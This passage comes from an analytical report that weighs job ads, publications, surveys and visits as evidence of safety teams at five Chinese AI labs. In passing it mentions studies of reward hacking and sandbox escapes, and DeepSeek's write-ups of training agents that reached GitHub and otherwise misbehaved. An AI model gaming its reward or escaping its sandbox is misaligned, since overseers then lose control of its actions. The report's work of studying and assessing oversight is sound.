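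In its other answers, Zhipu confirmed that it had not published a safety framework, two years after it promised one in Seoul. It also claimed to have an emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Keeping one person on duty all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, but engineers with other jobs could share the roster by being on call.

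Outsiders can't easily check these survey answers, and companies have an obvious reason to make their teams sound larger. The experts gave Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus and DeepSeek an F, though these grades partly measure openness, since answering the survey is one of the indicators. The experts also credited Alibaba with a two-layer safety strategy involving both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team, which supports the view that safety work is spread across the group.

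Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four companies that didn't respond to the Future of Life Institute's survey: Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Not responding is weak evidence that a company had nothing to report. According to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't answer the July 2025 survey, while xAI did. Anthropic had safety staff in 2025 and received the highest grade in 2026. DeepSeek's silence does fit a pattern, since AI Frontiers noted that it was also absent when Chinese companies renewed their domestic safety commitments in 2025.

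Repeated surveys could eventually show whether a safety team is growing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. If Zhipu reports the size of its safety team each time, using the same definition, the change will be more useful than any single answer.

Company visits have similar limits. The Lingua Sinica writer, who visited DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud with other foreign specialists in May 2026, warned readers that the people they met were doing their best to make a good impression. A Chinese newspaper quoted one of them as calling the trip a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. A visitor could still learn things that no document contains, such as whether anyone can name the person in charge of testing for biological risks.

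### The two methods side by side

| | Job ads and team news | Papers and technical reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they measure | plans to hire, and how a company names its units | finished work that a company chose to release |
| Delay | days after the decision to hire, but months before the new person does any work | months after the work; 22 of the 31 Chinese safety results came out after the model's launch |
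| Cost to fake | low, since an ad or a new team name costs almost nothing | low for a general claim, high for a result that others can rerun |
| Likely false positives | ordinary training called "alignment", network security called *anquan*, renamed teams | interns and professors, managers who sign everything, papers unconnected to a released model |
| Likely false negatives | referrals, internal transfers, compliance staff, part-time work | private tests, product safeguards, reviewers, people who never write |

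Counting safety staff by team name produces an especially large false positive at ByteDance, whose "AI data and safety" department mostly supplies training data. Counting papers would avoid this error, because people who buy and clean data rarely publish safety papers.

The next table shows what each method found at the five companies.

| Company | Job ads and team news | Publications | Survey, July 2026 |
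| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | a new department, ten researchers wanted | at most one safety paper among four on its Responsible AI page | not assessed |
| Alibaba | a head of safety at the model lab, no known safety ad | Qwen3Guard, research on reward hacking and sandbox escapes | no answer |
| DeepSeek | no known safety ad, probably no safety department | detailed admissions about agents, uneven testing of models | no answer |
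| Zhipu | committees and a "blue army", no known safety ad | tests and a delayed release for GLM-5.3 | "Safety Center", 10+ technical staff |
| Moonshot | no known safety ad or team | admissions about Kimi K3's crashes | not assessed |

The methods agree that visible frontier safety work was thin at all five companies before the autumn of 2026, and that Moonshot is the hardest to assess. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because a secretive company tends to publish few papers and also to name few teams.

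Job and team signals differ most from publications for DeepSeek and ByteDance. ByteDance is far ahead on hiring and structure, with a department for severe risks and a public search for staff, while DeepSeek has no visible safety role. DeepSeek looks better on publications because it has described its agents' misbehaviour in more detail than the other Chinese labs, whereas the ByteDance team with the most relevant name has mostly published on agents' memory and search.

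Publication delay explains most of the mismatch between team signals and papers at ByteDance. Its department was only announced in October, and research started then would hardly be published by December. The earlier papers show some of its staff's previous work.

It is harder to tell from DeepSeek's publications whether it has a safety team. Somebody had to notice that the model was reaching GitHub, work out how, and write it up. But DeepSeek needed to do this anyway to avoid wasting computing power, and the engineers who train its agents could have done it without a safety team. The comparison of how easily users get around safeguards is better evidence for a team, because it doesn't save computing power in training. DeepSeek has published such tests for some models, though apparently not for all.

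A rough calculation shows how an observer might combine the two kinds of evidence. The observer might start with a 50% probability that DeepSeek has a dedicated safety team of five, and guess that a lab with such a team would publish papers like these 80% of the time, while a lab without one would do so 50% of the time. The papers would then raise the probability of a team to about 62%.

In June, DeepSeek wanted to at least double every department, but the coverage mentioned no safety jobs. The observer guesses that the chance of this was 30% if DeepSeek had a separate safety team and 90% if it didn't, which lowers the probability of a team to about 35%. All four guesses are debatable. An observer who thought journalists would easily overlook a safety job might use 60% instead of 30%, which would leave the probability at about 52%. The papers are certainly better evidence of safety *work*.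 The ads bear more directly on whether there is a separate team, but only because DeepSeek announced such a broad expansion.

Job and team signals are therefore probably right about one thing and publications about another. DeepSeek has people who can do serious alignment work and probably does it as part of building agents. ByteDance has set aside a safety group but has not yet published much safety research.

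### Which evidence to use for which question

Job ads are useful evidence because they usually describe duties candidly and show outsiders what kind of person a lab wants earlier than any other source does. A company that exaggerated or hid the safety content of a job would attract the wrong applicants or miss the right ones. Applicants also need details that a press release would leave out, such as whether they will read violent material or write exploit code.

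Publications are easier to check than job and team signals. All five companies have released the weights of at least some of their models, so other researchers can repeat many of the tests and catch a false result. A paper also takes months of skilled work, whereas a company can post a safety ad to look responsible and never fill the job. Publications are also more practical evidence for Chinese labs, because the search for safety ads has so far turned up almost nothing outside ByteDance, while each of the other four companies has published something relevant.

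Job ads and announcements, preferably from monthly snapshots, are the best evidence of whether a lab is starting or expanding its safety work. Surveys are the next best, and papers rank last because they are published later. Someone who read only papers would not have known about ByteDance's department in December.

Papers are better evidence of the kind of safety work existing staff do, while job ads are better evidence for future staff. When the two conflict, as when a "responsible AI" team publishes on literature search, the papers should count for more, because they describe work people have done.

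Only a result that names a particular model can show whether anyone has tested it for severe risks, so job ads are no use for this question. Technical reports are the best source, followed by tests by outsiders. Concordia AI, for example, runs a platform that independently evaluates frontier models, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Such tests show how a model behaves, regardless of who worked on it.

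A company's answer to a well-defined survey question is the best evidence of how many people work on safety, despite the incentive to exaggerate. Author lists on published papers are second best, once interns, professors and managers are removed. They usually undercount safety staff in the broad sense, but may come close for frontier safety if the lab publishes freely. Job ads are the weakest evidence, since a lab with three openings could have a safety team of ten or no team at all.

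None of these sources can establish that a lab has nobody working on frontier safety. The strongest evidence available to an outsider would be that the lab advertises jobs in every department but none in safety, publishes no dangerous-capability tests over several releases, and tells a survey that it has no frontier safety team. DeepSeek meets the first condition as far as anyone can tell and may partly meet the second, but it hasn't answered the survey.
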